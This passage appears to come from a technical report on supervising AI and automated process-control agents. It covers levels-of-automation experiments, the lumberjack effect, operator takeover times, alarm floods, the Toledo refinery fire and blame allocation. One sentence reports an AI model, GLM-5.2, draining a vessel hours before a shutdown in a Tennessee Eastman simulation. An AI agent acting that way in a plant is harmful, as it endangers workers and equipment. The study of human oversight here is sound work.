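- **Adaptable.** The participant chose which of the plant's four parts to hand over to the software.
- **Automatic.** The software ran everything. The participant watched and could switch any pump or valve to manual.

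The intermediate level is close to the confirmation level of the extruder agent. The experiment had no equivalent of the prediction or suggestion levels.

Each run included two demand changes, in which a customer wanted a different concentration or flow, and two faults. A fault was either a failure of the automation or a pump gradually losing flow without explicit warning. The participant had to step in at every level of automation. The table shows the average number of seconds out of range in each one-minute period, and the shutdowns in the minute after a fault.

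| Level | Before a change | During a change | After a change | After a fault | Shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The order reverses after a fault. Participants controlling the pumps manually were already adjusting them when one failed. Participants at the automatic level had to notice that the software wasn't handling the failure, switch the pump to manual, and then correct the flow.

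Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that the adaptable level would combine the good control of the automatic level with the quick recovery of manual operation. It gave good control but not quick recovery, and recovery was better at the intermediate level.

No significance tests are reported for these averages, and results varied far more between participants than between levels. The best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range after a fault and the worst 35. Practice also reduced the average, from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Still, everyone worked at all four levels, so the pattern can't come simply from weaker participants having had more automation.

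"Manual" in this experiment meant working pumps and valves by hand, which PID loops do in most plants. An agent that only chooses setpoints would replace less work, so it would probably bring smaller improvements in normal running and operator workload. The participants also practised manual control every day. Operators who seldom use it could lose more time after a fault than the participants did.

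#### Awareness barely changed

Le Blanc and colleagues' freeze questions hardly support the claim, stressed in their summary, that more automation led to poorer situation awareness. Asked what had happened in the previous three minutes, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 at the manual level, 5.74 at both middle levels and 5.73 at the automatic level. Asked which quantities were out of range at that moment, they scored lowest at the manual level, averaging 6.83 out of 7, compared with 6.94 to 6.95 at the others.

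Le Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the present was easier when the process was stable. Most scores were also too close to the maximum for a large difference to show. Neither question covered where the process was heading, which is what an operator most needs to know when a pump is slowly losing flow.

The SART ratings are no clearer. Participants found the plant most stable and least complex at the adaptable level, and most variable at the automatic level. The software repeatedly started and stopped pumps, letting the concentration swing within its limits, whereas the participants had learned to aim for a steady state. Poor awareness may explain the slow recovery at the automatic level, but this experiment didn't establish that.

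#### Reported load fell

Participants reported the highest demands on NASA-TLX at the manual level, followed by intermediate, adaptable and automatic. Le Blanc and colleagues give this order without the scores, so the size of the differences is unknown. Each questionnaire also covered a whole run with its two changes and two faults, so a participant could have found the run easier overall but the faults harder to handle.

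Participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between levels, though their recorded performance did. A plant therefore can't rely on its operators' judgment of which level keeps the product within specification. Frustration ratings were also hard to interpret, because some of the highest came from people who reported good performance and little difficulty. They may have been bored, or annoyed by the interface.

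### Calculating the trade-off

In the minutes during and after a demand change, the process was out of range for 18.6 seconds at the manual level and 5.3 seconds at the automatic level, a difference of 13.3 seconds. After a fault, it was out of range for 5.8 seconds at the manual level and 16.7 seconds at the automatic level, a difference of 10.9 seconds. Automatic control therefore does worse than manual control on this measure only if there are more than about 1.2 faults per demand change (13.3 / 10.9).

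The middle levels make the choice harder. This table shows the time out of range for one demand change plus the time for the faults that accompany it.

| Level | 0.1 faults per change | 1 fault per change | 2 faults per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 19.2 s | 24.4 s | 30.2 s |
| Intermediate | 15.5 s | 21.8 s | 28.8 s |
| Adaptable | 9.8 s | 20.5 s | 32.4 s |
| Automatic | 7.0 s | 22.0 s | 38.7 s |

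The experiment had one fault per change, and at that rate the four levels differ by at most four seconds. Most plants change their products or production rates far more often than their equipment fails, so the most realistic column is the first, where the automatic level clearly performs best.

The break-even point depends on which minutes are counted. Nothing flowed out of the mixing tank for 50 seconds of the changeover minute, so some of the time out of range may have done no harm. If only the minute after the change is counted, automatic control saves 7.0 seconds and the break-even point falls to 0.6 faults per change. Including the steady minutes before a change raises it, because manual control was 5.7 seconds worse in each of them, and a normal shift consists mostly of steady minutes.

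#### Why shutdowns may matter more

Seconds out of range also understate the harm of losing control. After a shutdown, the simulator reset the plant to a neutral state and the participant carried on. A real plant might need hours to restart.

Participants had 0.13 shutdowns per fault at the automatic level and 0.06 at the manual level, a difference of 7 per 100 faults. If a shutdown loses four hours of production (14,400 seconds) and each second out of range loses one second, the additional shutdowns mean 0.07 × 14,400 = 1,008 seconds of lost production per fault, over 90 times the 10.9 seconds from before. If automatic control saves 13.3 seconds per demand change, the plant needs about 77 demand changes per fault to break even.

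However, seven shutdowns occurred during or after demand changes at the manual level and only one at the automatic level, with about 127 changes at each. Avoiding those six shutdowns would be worth about 680 seconds per change, which brings the break-even point back to 0.7 faults per change. The calculation should include this benefit only if the plant's operators sometimes lose control during a changeover. If its control loops already handle changeovers safely, the figure of 77 changes per fault is the better guide.

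The shutdown figures depend heavily on individual participants, though. One had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, roughly half of all shutdowns that followed a fault, while three had none. An engineer can reuse the calculation method but should replace the Idaho numbers with results from the plant's own operators.

### Other experiments that compared levels

Endsley and Kaber's experiment used a simpler task, in which 30 students had to eliminate boxes of different sizes and colours before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They tested their ten levels of automation in ten-minute trials. In half of the trials, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time.

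Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer carried out their decisions. This benefit held only while the automation worked. Recovery was slowest at levels where students or the computer queued boxes in advance, perhaps because students were thinking about later boxes when the automation failed. A process-control agent's list of approved changes waiting for execution might have a similar effect.

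Load and awareness followed a different pattern. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, students had a lower workload and higher awareness when the computer selected the option. Performance was worse when student and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The suggestion level may have the same problem, since the operator can compare the agent's ideas with new ones. But there were only 60 failure trials, an average of six per level, and the study's task of clearing boxes from a screen has little in common with diagnosing an extruder.

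In a 2009 nuclear-plant simulation, mental demand was significantly lower in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode, but participants found the automatic mode frustrating. Their situation awareness was similar in both. The overall NASA-TLX score combines mental demand and frustration, so a plant that looks only at that score could miss a change in either.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment in which agents helped people identify targets. Participants correctly identified significantly fewer targets when working manually than when working with agents that asked for consent or allowed a veto. Workload and stress also differed between levels of automation.

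The most useful recent experiment on recovery, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), used an air traffic control task with 204 students in two equal groups. For one group, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

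Both groups of students caught about the same number of the conflicts that the automation missed, but those with the more automatic system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught. Their workload was slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08).

### The lumberjack effect and professional crews

Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Its main support is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, whose 18 studies mostly tested students. Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance while the automation worked. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness beforehand.

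Across these studies, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with poorer awareness and fault recovery. Only some of the studies reported workload, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe the workload pattern as weaker than the one for routine performance.

#### The nuclear simulator study

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how the degree of automation affected licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room. The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden research laboratory in Norway. Eight crews of three carried out test procedures on a pressure-relief system, once by hand and three times with different degrees of help from software, and a valve stuck open each time.

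Jamieson and Skraaning found no loss of performance in handling the fault and no reduction in workload as automation increased, but awareness rose. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

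1. **The automation didn't fail.** The valve stuck, while the software kept working. Software that helps crews to deal with faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve. This objection is correct about the theory, which concerns failures of the automation itself. But operators have to deal with stuck valves too, so the study is still relevant to that half of the problem.
2. **The awareness measure was unsuitable.** After each run, the operators rated how important various process parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning respond in their slides that the measure had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. That doesn't answer the point about the valve, and the reported rise in awareness is doubtful as a result.
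3. **The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.** They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. In Jamieson and Skraaning's slides this result is statistically stronger than the rise in awareness, which only just reached the 5% limit. Ratings can be wrong, as those in Idaho were, but licensed operators' complaints deserve some weight.
4. **Eight crews may be too few.** With so few, a real difference in recovery could easily have failed to reach significance. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. An experiment of this size can't distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one.
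5. **There was no measure of routine performance.** The lumberjack effect predicts a gain in normal operation and a loss after a failure. A study that didn't measure the gain can test only part of the prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They kept their conclusion and still warned designers that evidence from complex work was lacking.

A 2002 experiment on a French nuclear simulator also supports their position. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting recovery, awareness or workload. The fifth objection doesn't apply to this study because it measured routine performance. However, the participants worked alone rather than in crews and didn't have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

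In 2009, Halden's researchers also studied crews using automation that started up a whole plant and took it to 50% power. They searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what the process was doing and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

Wickens and colleagues are right that the 2020 study can't refute the lumberjack effect. But their objections aren't evidence that the effect occurs in professional crews, which they agree is still an open question. A plant should test for slower recovery before it moves an agent to the automatic level. It shouldn't assume that its experienced operators are immune, or put a figure from a student experiment into its safety case.

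#### Studies still under way

More evidence may come from a series of experiments at Halden, running until 2026, in which single operators supervise a simulated small reactor. Skraaning's 2024 presentation, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out the plan but gives no results. The experiments concentrate on failures where each automatic system works as intended but the plant still gets into trouble, for instance because a faulty sensor gives the software a wrong reading or two systems work against each other. An extruder agent with a faulty pressure sensor would fail in this way. It would calculate correctly from bad data, and the screen might show no sign of a fault.

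Many experiments use students, partly because trained operators are scarce. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments with novices, followed by a check with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A chemical or plastics company could do the same on a smaller scale by using trainees to find the weak points of a test and then running the final version with its own shift crews.

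How far the older findings apply to generative AI is also uncertain. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained people doing bounded tasks, and that nobody knows whether it holds for the untrained public. Control-room operators who supervise a language-model agent are trained and have a bounded task, so the older findings are a better guide for them than for people using a chatbot at home.

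### Average load and load during a fault

Heider and colleagues claim that higher levels of automation reduce the mental load of coming up with solutions. Average load also mostly fell at higher levels in the experiments. Reported load fell with each level in Idaho, mental demand fell in the 2009 nuclear simulation, and the meta-analysis showed a similar but weaker pattern. Griffiths and colleagues found only a slight, non-significant reduction, and Jamieson and Skraaning found none among professionals. A modest reduction is likely for people who would otherwise do much of the work by hand, but the evidence of a reduction for experienced operators in a well-automated plant is poor.

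None of these experiments separately measured the load of devising solutions. At Idaho's intermediate level, the software supplied a remedy for every drift, yet participants reported a higher load than at any level except manual. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the load fell when the computer took over selecting an option. Both results suggest that much of the relief comes from not having to decide and act, rather than from not having to think of options. If so, an agent at the suggestion level may relieve the operator less than Heider and colleagues expect.

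There is little evidence on mental load during a fault, and none of the process-control experiments reports it separately for each level. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) presents a better instrument, developed for automated driving. It is a questionnaire in which 7 of the 19 questions cover only the moment when the driver takes back control. In a test with 25 people, the load of taking over averaged 3.2 on a seven-point scale, or about 45 out of 100. A plant could adapt the idea by asking operators to rate their load separately for the quiet part of a simulator run and for the fault.

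Workload also depends on when the automation helps. In the driving experiment described in *Adaptive automation*, people reported the lowest workload when automatic steering switched on while another task distracted them. They reported a higher workload when the car drove itself and returned control to them during the distraction. Researchers call systems "clumsy automation" when they add work at busy moments and do little to even out the load at quiet ones. An extruder agent would be clumsy if it ran the line unaided all morning and then handed it to the operator, with eight parameters to set, as soon as a bad batch of granulate arrived.

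High load just before a failure can impair recovery. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students to rate their workload every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 10. For each point by which a student's workload exceeded that student's own average, the odds of resolving a conflict that the software had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. An earlier study by the same group found no such effect. Relieving a busy operator could therefore improve recovery, even though the more automatic system slowed it. The two findings are compatible because an operator can be too busy to notice a fault or too far removed from the process to respond quickly. A single workload score for the whole shift would not reveal either problem.

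## Keeping the operator able to take over

An operator who takes over from an agent at the automatic level has to do work that the agent may have done alone for months. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and removes the practice they need to do them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator then has to check that the automation works and take over when it doesn't. This is a tendency that a careful designer can avoid, but it fits the extruder agent, whose operator sets two parameters by hand only because the agent has no connection to them.

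Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Manual skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Such a person can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. However, the studies compared beginners with experts and did not follow experts who had stopped practising, so they don't show how fast people lose the skill.

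Manual skill also matters less when PID loops keep running beneath the agent, because an operator who takes over only has to enter setpoints. It matters a great deal on the distillation column in Yokkaichi, where the operator has to adjust two valves by hand.

For an extruder, losing knowledge is the greater danger. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they recall best what they use often. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid operator RTE count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging effects an assistant could have in a control room. They base this partly on Bainbridge and report no measurements,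 so their concern is informed but adds no independent evidence.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. In the Idaho experiment, recovery was slower at the automatic level, which is consistent with this problem, although awareness scores hardly differed between levels.

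Monitoring is meant to keep the operator able to take over, but people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice if the alarms fail. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory studies of vigilance and probably applies better to a quiet night in a control room than to a shift on a factory floor, where the operator has other reasons to look at the line.

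Bainbridge's argument is weakest on whether an operator can judge the agent's decisions. She says that if a computer decides better than a person, the person who has to judge its decisions has "an impossible task". An operator can't tell whether a setting is the best one, but it only has to be good enough, and on the extruder the operator can see that from the pressure within minutes. Her point is stronger when the harm comes late, as in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, where GLM-5.2 drained a vessel hours before the shutdown.

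Finally, operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are likely to have neither. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get less practice than those at a plant with frequent alarms.

### How long a takeover takes

A takeover has five stages, and each one uses up time:

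1. **Detect.** The operator notices the alarm and takes it seriously.
2. **Diagnose.** The operator works out whether the agent, a sensor or a piece of equipment has failed. A second fault makes this much harder.
3. **Decide.** The operator chooses whether to correct the process, hold it steady or shut it down.
4. **Act.** Someone changes a setpoint or closes a valve. This may involve a radio call, protective clothing and a walk.
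5. **Wait.** The process responds. A large valve may have to close slowly to avoid a pressure surge, and the level keeps rising until it has closed.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, from Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, uses three stages: detection, diagnosis and action. Deciding and waiting should have separate entries because a plant can shorten the time spent deciding by writing down in advance when to shut down, but can do little to shorten the wait.

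Suppose that the level in a tank is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and the safety instrumented system trips at 90%, stopping the inflow. The time available to the operator is

t = (trip level − alarm level) / rate of rise

An alarm at 80% leaves (90 − 80) / 2 = 5 minutes before the trip. Suppose the operator needs one minute to detect the problem, two to diagnose it, one to decide and two to act, and the process takes one more to respond. The total is seven minutes, so an alarm at 80% comes too late for this operator to prevent the trip. An alarm at 70% leaves 10 minutes, with three to spare. The highest alarm setting that would work is 90 − 2 × 7 = 76%.

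All these figures are assumed, and each plant has to measure its own. The Process Safety Leadership Group recommends walking through the task with operators to find the minimum time, then adding an allowance for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems. Operators may hesitate to stop production if they expect criticism afterwards. With two extra minutes for such delays, the alarm has to be set at 72% or lower.

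The calculation should also use the fastest plausible rise. At 3 points a minute, even the alarm at 70% leaves only 6 minutes and 40 seconds. But an engineer can lower the alarm only so far. If the level often reaches 68% in normal running, an alarm at 67% will often sound when nothing is wrong, and operators will learn to ignore it. When no setting leaves enough time, the response has to be automatic.

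#### When the agent hides the fault

Bainbridge warns that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. Suppose an agent holds the tank's level at 60% while a faulty inlet valve lets in more and more liquid. The agent keeps the level steady for 50 minutes by opening the outlet one percentage point a minute, from 50% to 100%. The level then starts to rise because the outlet can't open any further, and the operator learns of the fault when the agent can no longer compensate for it.

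An alarm on the outlet valve at 80% would sound after 30 minutes, 20 minutes before the level began to change. An agent therefore needs alarms on how much of its control range it is using, as well as on the variable it controls.

#### How much a plant may count on the operator

In the tank example, the plant loses some production if the operator responds late. Without an automatic trip, the same delay could cause an overflow, and the plant has to justify relying on a person to prevent it.

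The British safety regulator, HSE, says in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that an alarm and the operator's response to it can count as a low-integrity safety function if the plant claims that they reduce the risk by a factor of up to ten. If the plant claims a larger reduction, HSE treats the alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system.

Even a tenfold reduction in risk is ambitious. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a consultancy's white paper, assumes that operators respond correctly 90% of the time, but only if they have clear indications, training and more than 20 minutes to respond, and somebody is always monitoring the process. The operator with the alarm at 70% has half that time. The equipment can also fail, and example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* put the probability at 4.5% with ordinary control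 hardware. Together, the two figures give a failure probability of about 14% (1 − 0.9 × 0.955), which is roughly a sevenfold reduction in risk.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day in detail.

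In the morning, a leak of naphtha, a flammable liquid, forced the refinery to shut down one unit and bypass another. The crude oil tower kept running, but its naphtha could now flow to only one place. Managers considered shutting down the tower or recirculating its oil but decided against both. Nobody passed the guidance from that meeting on to the night shift.

Shortly before 5 p.m., a control-room operator cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the tower's feed, to reduce the flow of naphtha. The abrupt change upset the tower instead. At about 5:40, the level in a drum that collects the tower's naphtha rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. At more than 12 percentage points a minute, an alarm set 20 points below a trip would leave the operator less than 100 seconds to respond.

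The operators had no instructions for this. One of them opened a valve and sent the naphtha to the bypassed unit, where it overflowed into a second drum that normally holds only fuel gas. That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The radio call asking workers outside to check it came at 6:16 or 6:17 (the Board gives both times). Detection alone therefore took about as long as the whole takeover in the tank example. The workers drained the drum as fast as they could, and some of the naphtha went onto the ground. It ignited at 6:46. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

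#### The alarms

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. The usual threshold for an alarm flood, meaning more alarms than one person can handle, is ten in ten minutes. From the start of the night shift until the fire, the rate was between 24 and 281 every ten minutes. In the minutes between the drum's alarm and the radio call, 55 alarms came in.

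The most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the bypassed unit to the fuel gas drum, which indicated the source of the liquid. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30. The Board found no evidence that anybody in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily silenced two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower.

#### What the accident says about automation

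The report describes no process-control agent, so the accident is not evidence of how such agents fail. It also does not show that automation had eroded anyone's skill. One of the two control-room operators had worked there alone for less than a month and had had little time to build up experience, while the other had six years of experience.

The accident does support Bainbridge's last step. The ordinary controls could not stabilise the process, and the operators had to take over when it was at its worst. One of them recalled that "almost everything's in manual" while alarms kept coming in. The Board lists the alarm flood as one of five contributing causes and thinks that less overloaded operators might have found the source and stopped the flow. That is a judgement about what might have happened, though a similar overflow in 2019 ended without a fire after operators closed the valve in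 time.

The Board's main remedy was more automation of a simple kind, so the accident is not an argument for manual control. The Board recommended engineered safeguards against overfilling that don't rely solely on people, and noted that an interlock could have closed the valve when the level in the tower was too high. The project's design team had considered such an interlock in 2016 and may have deleted it.

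### Manual running and simulator training

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On the extruder, the operator would choose the settings while the agent went on calculating its own without applying them. Afterwards, the operator could compare the two sets of settings to see where they differed, and the engineers could use the comparison to see whether the operator could still do the job.

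Running the plant manually for half an hour in a 12-hour shift usually loses little of the agent's benefit, since it is only about 4% of the running time. If the agent cuts energy use by 5%, the lost savings are about 0.2% of energy use. Operators should not do this at a plant where half an hour of manual running would endanger people or ruin a batch, but the people responsible for such a plant should also work out what will happen when the agent stops.

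The evidence for manual running is mostly Bainbridge's reasoning. In Idaho, people who practised every day lost less time after faults by the fourth day, but they were learning a new plant, so the result doesn't show how much practice an expert needs. Operators may want more manual running than they get. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual.

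Running a process manually in calm conditions doesn't teach operators to handle faults, so they also need simulators. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions and a dynamic one to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

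The Toledo refinery had a simulator for at least one other unit but none for the crude oil tower. Its operators often qualified with little or no experience of upsets and learned to manage them on the running plant, which seems a very poor place to learn. The Board believes that practice on a simulator or in drills would have helped, though one accident can't prove that.

A plant's simulator should include the agent and its failures, such as a wrong setting or a stuck sensor whose readings the agent keeps using. The trainer can time each of the five stages and put the results into the takeover calculation. A simulator session could show, for example, that diagnosis takes six minutes instead of the assumed two, which would mean the alarm at 70% comes too late.

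### Showing what the agent is doing

A screen that shows what the agent is doing and why ought to shorten diagnosis. Human-factors researchers call this transparency, but in fields such as network design, a transparent system is one that users don't notice at all (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020). *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately kept an automatic flight-control function in the background. Anyone buying a "transparent" agent should ask the supplier which meaning is intended.

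*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the best test of transparency in control rooms, three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In two of them, the screens showed the workings of individual automation components, such as controllers, interlocks and protections, and the crews appeared to perform better. In the third, an automated agent carried out procedures and a dedicated display showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear.

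The reason for that failure is unclear, because the third experiment also differed from the others in both the automation and the way the screen presented it. The result therefore doesn't show that the display did harm. But a process-control agent that adjusts several setpoints to reach a goal is more like the procedure agent than like a single controller, so its designer can't assume that an explanation panel will help.

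Other research on agents is no more encouraging. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the most prominent model for agent transparency, which came from US military research. Performance improved in some experiments but not in others. Effects on workload were weak or limited to certain aspects, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. The experimenters had also interpreted the model differently from one screen to the next, so the experiments did not all test the same thing.

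More information also takes time to read. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. She also wonders whether people learn less about a process from a display so good that they hardly need to think.

Given this evidence, a cautious designer would start by showing information about individual parameters. Similar to the displays that worked, the screen could show the current setpoint beside each heating zone of the extruder, along with the agent's last change and how close the value is to the agent's limit. A panel explaining the agent's overall plan may be worth adding, but the plant should first test on a simulator whether it helps operators diagnose faults faster.

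### Limits on alarm rates

The International Society of Automation recommends in its standard 18.2 that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the target even if one operator spends most of a shift in an alarm flood. The Toledo console met the target in most months of 2022, and it averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour on the day before the fire.

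A plant that relies on operators to take over also needs a limit on alarms during an upset. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, considers 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset hard to cope with, and says more than 100 are likely to make operators give up on the alarm system. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's new owner began after the accident to analyse alarm floods daily and track every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

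Engineers can remove many repeated alarms with a deadband. An alarm that sounds at 70% might clear only below 68%, so a level hovering around 70% sets it off once instead of dozens of times. At Toledo this would have helped, but not enough. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times. If each had sounded only once, the rate would still have been 27 in ten minutes. To get below ten, the system would also have had to suppress alarms that no longer mattered, such as those from equipment already shut down. Otherwise somebody had to stop the process. Under the refinery's new procedure, which defines when to do that, operators would have stopped the tower or put it into recirculation before noon, according to the Board.

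The agent's messages should be counted along with the alarms. An agent that makes twelve proposals an hour adds two messages every ten minutes, a fifth of the flood threshold, even in normal operation. During an upset, the agent should send only what the operator needs to take over.

### How many units one person can supervise

At Toledo, one person normally ran the controls for six areas of the refinery. On the night of the fire there were two, and they were still overwhelmed. Adding a person helps less when the same problem disrupts all the areas.

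Average workload is a poor basis for limiting how many tanks one operator supervises. Suppose that each tank is like the one above, with an alarm at 70%, and needs one seven-minute takeover at a random time in an eight-hour shift. Four tanks take up 28 minutes, or 6% of the shift, so by this measure the operator could handle many more.

The trouble comes when two takeovers coincide. Each alarm leaves ten minutes. If the second alarm sounds four minutes after the first, the operator finishes the first takeover three minutes later, needs seven more for the second, and is just in time. If it sounds any sooner, the second tank trips. For n tanks, the expected number of such clashes per shift is about

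n(n − 1) × 4 / 480

| Tanks per operator | Share of the shift spent on takeovers | Clashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | One in 60 shifts |
| 4 | 6% | One in 10 shifts |
| 8 | 12% | About one in 2 shifts |

Doubling the number of tanks from four to eight doubles the work but makes clashes nearly five times as frequent. With the alarms set at 76%, which leaves no spare time, the window grows from four minutes to seven and every figure in the last column gets worse by three-quarters. An earlier alarm therefore also lets one person supervise more units.

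The formula assumes that faults are independent, so it gives the best case. Extruders that share a batch of granulate, a cooling supply or a version of the agent can all fail within minutes of each other. For these extruders, the plant should work out how many takeovers one shared failure would require at once. It should then either have enough people within reach or make sure the fallback controllers can hold the remaining lines until the operator gets to them.

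## Deciding who answers for an adjustment

An operator who supervises eight tanks and misses the second of two overlapping alarms may have failed at a task nobody could have done. The plant's records will still show an alarm, the operator's name and no response. Heider and colleagues leave supervisory responsibility with the operator at the higher levels of automation. A plant that does the same must make sure the operator can fairly carry that responsibility.

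### Task, blame and liability

People who ask "who was responsible?" after a bad adjustment may want to know who had the **task** of choosing or checking the setting, which a function table lists in advance. They may want to know who is to **blame**, meaning who did less than others could reasonably expect. Or they may want to know who is **liable**, meaning who legally has to pay compensation or a fine.

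The party assigned to choose a setting, the party to blame for any harm and the party legally liable for it are often different. At the automatic level, the agent is assigned to choose the setting, but nobody can sensibly blame software or take it to court. A supplier may be liable to an injured worker without having been careless, and an employer usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes to others at work.

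### Four conditions for fair blame

It is fair to blame a supervisor for a harmful setting only if all of these conditions held:

1. **Knowledge.** The supervisor could have known that the setting was wrong, from information that was within reach and in a usable form. A line in a log that nobody opens during a shift doesn't count.
2. **Time.** After the supervisor could first have known, enough time remained for the whole takeover, from noticing the problem to the response of the process.
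3. **Authority.** The supervisor could refuse the setting or stop the agent without asking anyone, and without fear of punishment for lost production.
4. **Training.** The supervisor had practised this kind of intervention recently enough to be able to do it.

If a condition failed, the blame belongs largely to whoever should have provided it. The plant manager decides how many lines one person supervises, and so largely determines how much time that person has. The supplier and the data scientist decide what the screen displays. Operators can also undermine a condition themselves, and one who silenced an alarm for no good reason can't then plead ignorance of what it would have reported.

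### One harmful setting at four levels

In this invented case, a plastics plant switches to a cheaper granulate that starts to break down above 192 °C. A job card at the line gives the limit. During a night shift the extruder's pressure drifts out of range, and a new setting raises heating zone 3 from 188 to 198 °C. The pressure returns to 183 bar, as the agent predicted. But the overheated plastic gives off fumes, and three hours later a worker beside the line needs medical treatment. All the strip made since the change is brittle.

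Several people had contributed before the shift began:

- The process engineer had set the upper limit for zone 3 at 200 °C for the old granulate, and left it there.
- The data scientist had trained the agent to aim for the right pressure, with no penalty for overheating. A validation report warned that the model covered only the old granulate, but the data scientist sent it to nobody except the process engineer.
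- The plant manager had approved the new granulate without asking anyone to check the agent.
- The software supplier's manual told customers to review all limits after a change of material, but its screen had no place to display a material's limit.

#### Prediction level

The operator thought of 198 °C, asked the agent for a prediction and then entered that setting. The job card was within reach, there was no hurry, and the operator was free to choose a cooler setting and had years of practice doing so. All four conditions held, so the operator deserves a large share of the blame.

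The others also bear some responsibility. The process engineer's limit let the machine accept the value. The data scientist and the supplier had provided a prediction that was correct about pressure but may have reassured the operator about everything else. The plant manager had introduced the material without a briefing. An investigator needs the question put to the agent, the entry at the machine, the version of the job card on display and the operator's training record to establish this.

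#### Suggestion level

The agent offered three settings, and the operator applied the top one. The other two were cooler and would have worked. The operator still had time and was free to choose, but now had to compare three lists of eight values with a card that the screen didn't mention. The plant manager had paid for training in using the screen but not in checking a suggestion against a material's limits.

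Here the data scientist has more to answer for, because the search reached 198 °C only because it had no penalty on heat. The process engineer's limit allowed that temperature, and the supplier's ranking put the result first. The log has to contain the whole list in the order displayed, since recording only the setting the operator entered would make it look like the operator's own idea.

#### Confirmation level

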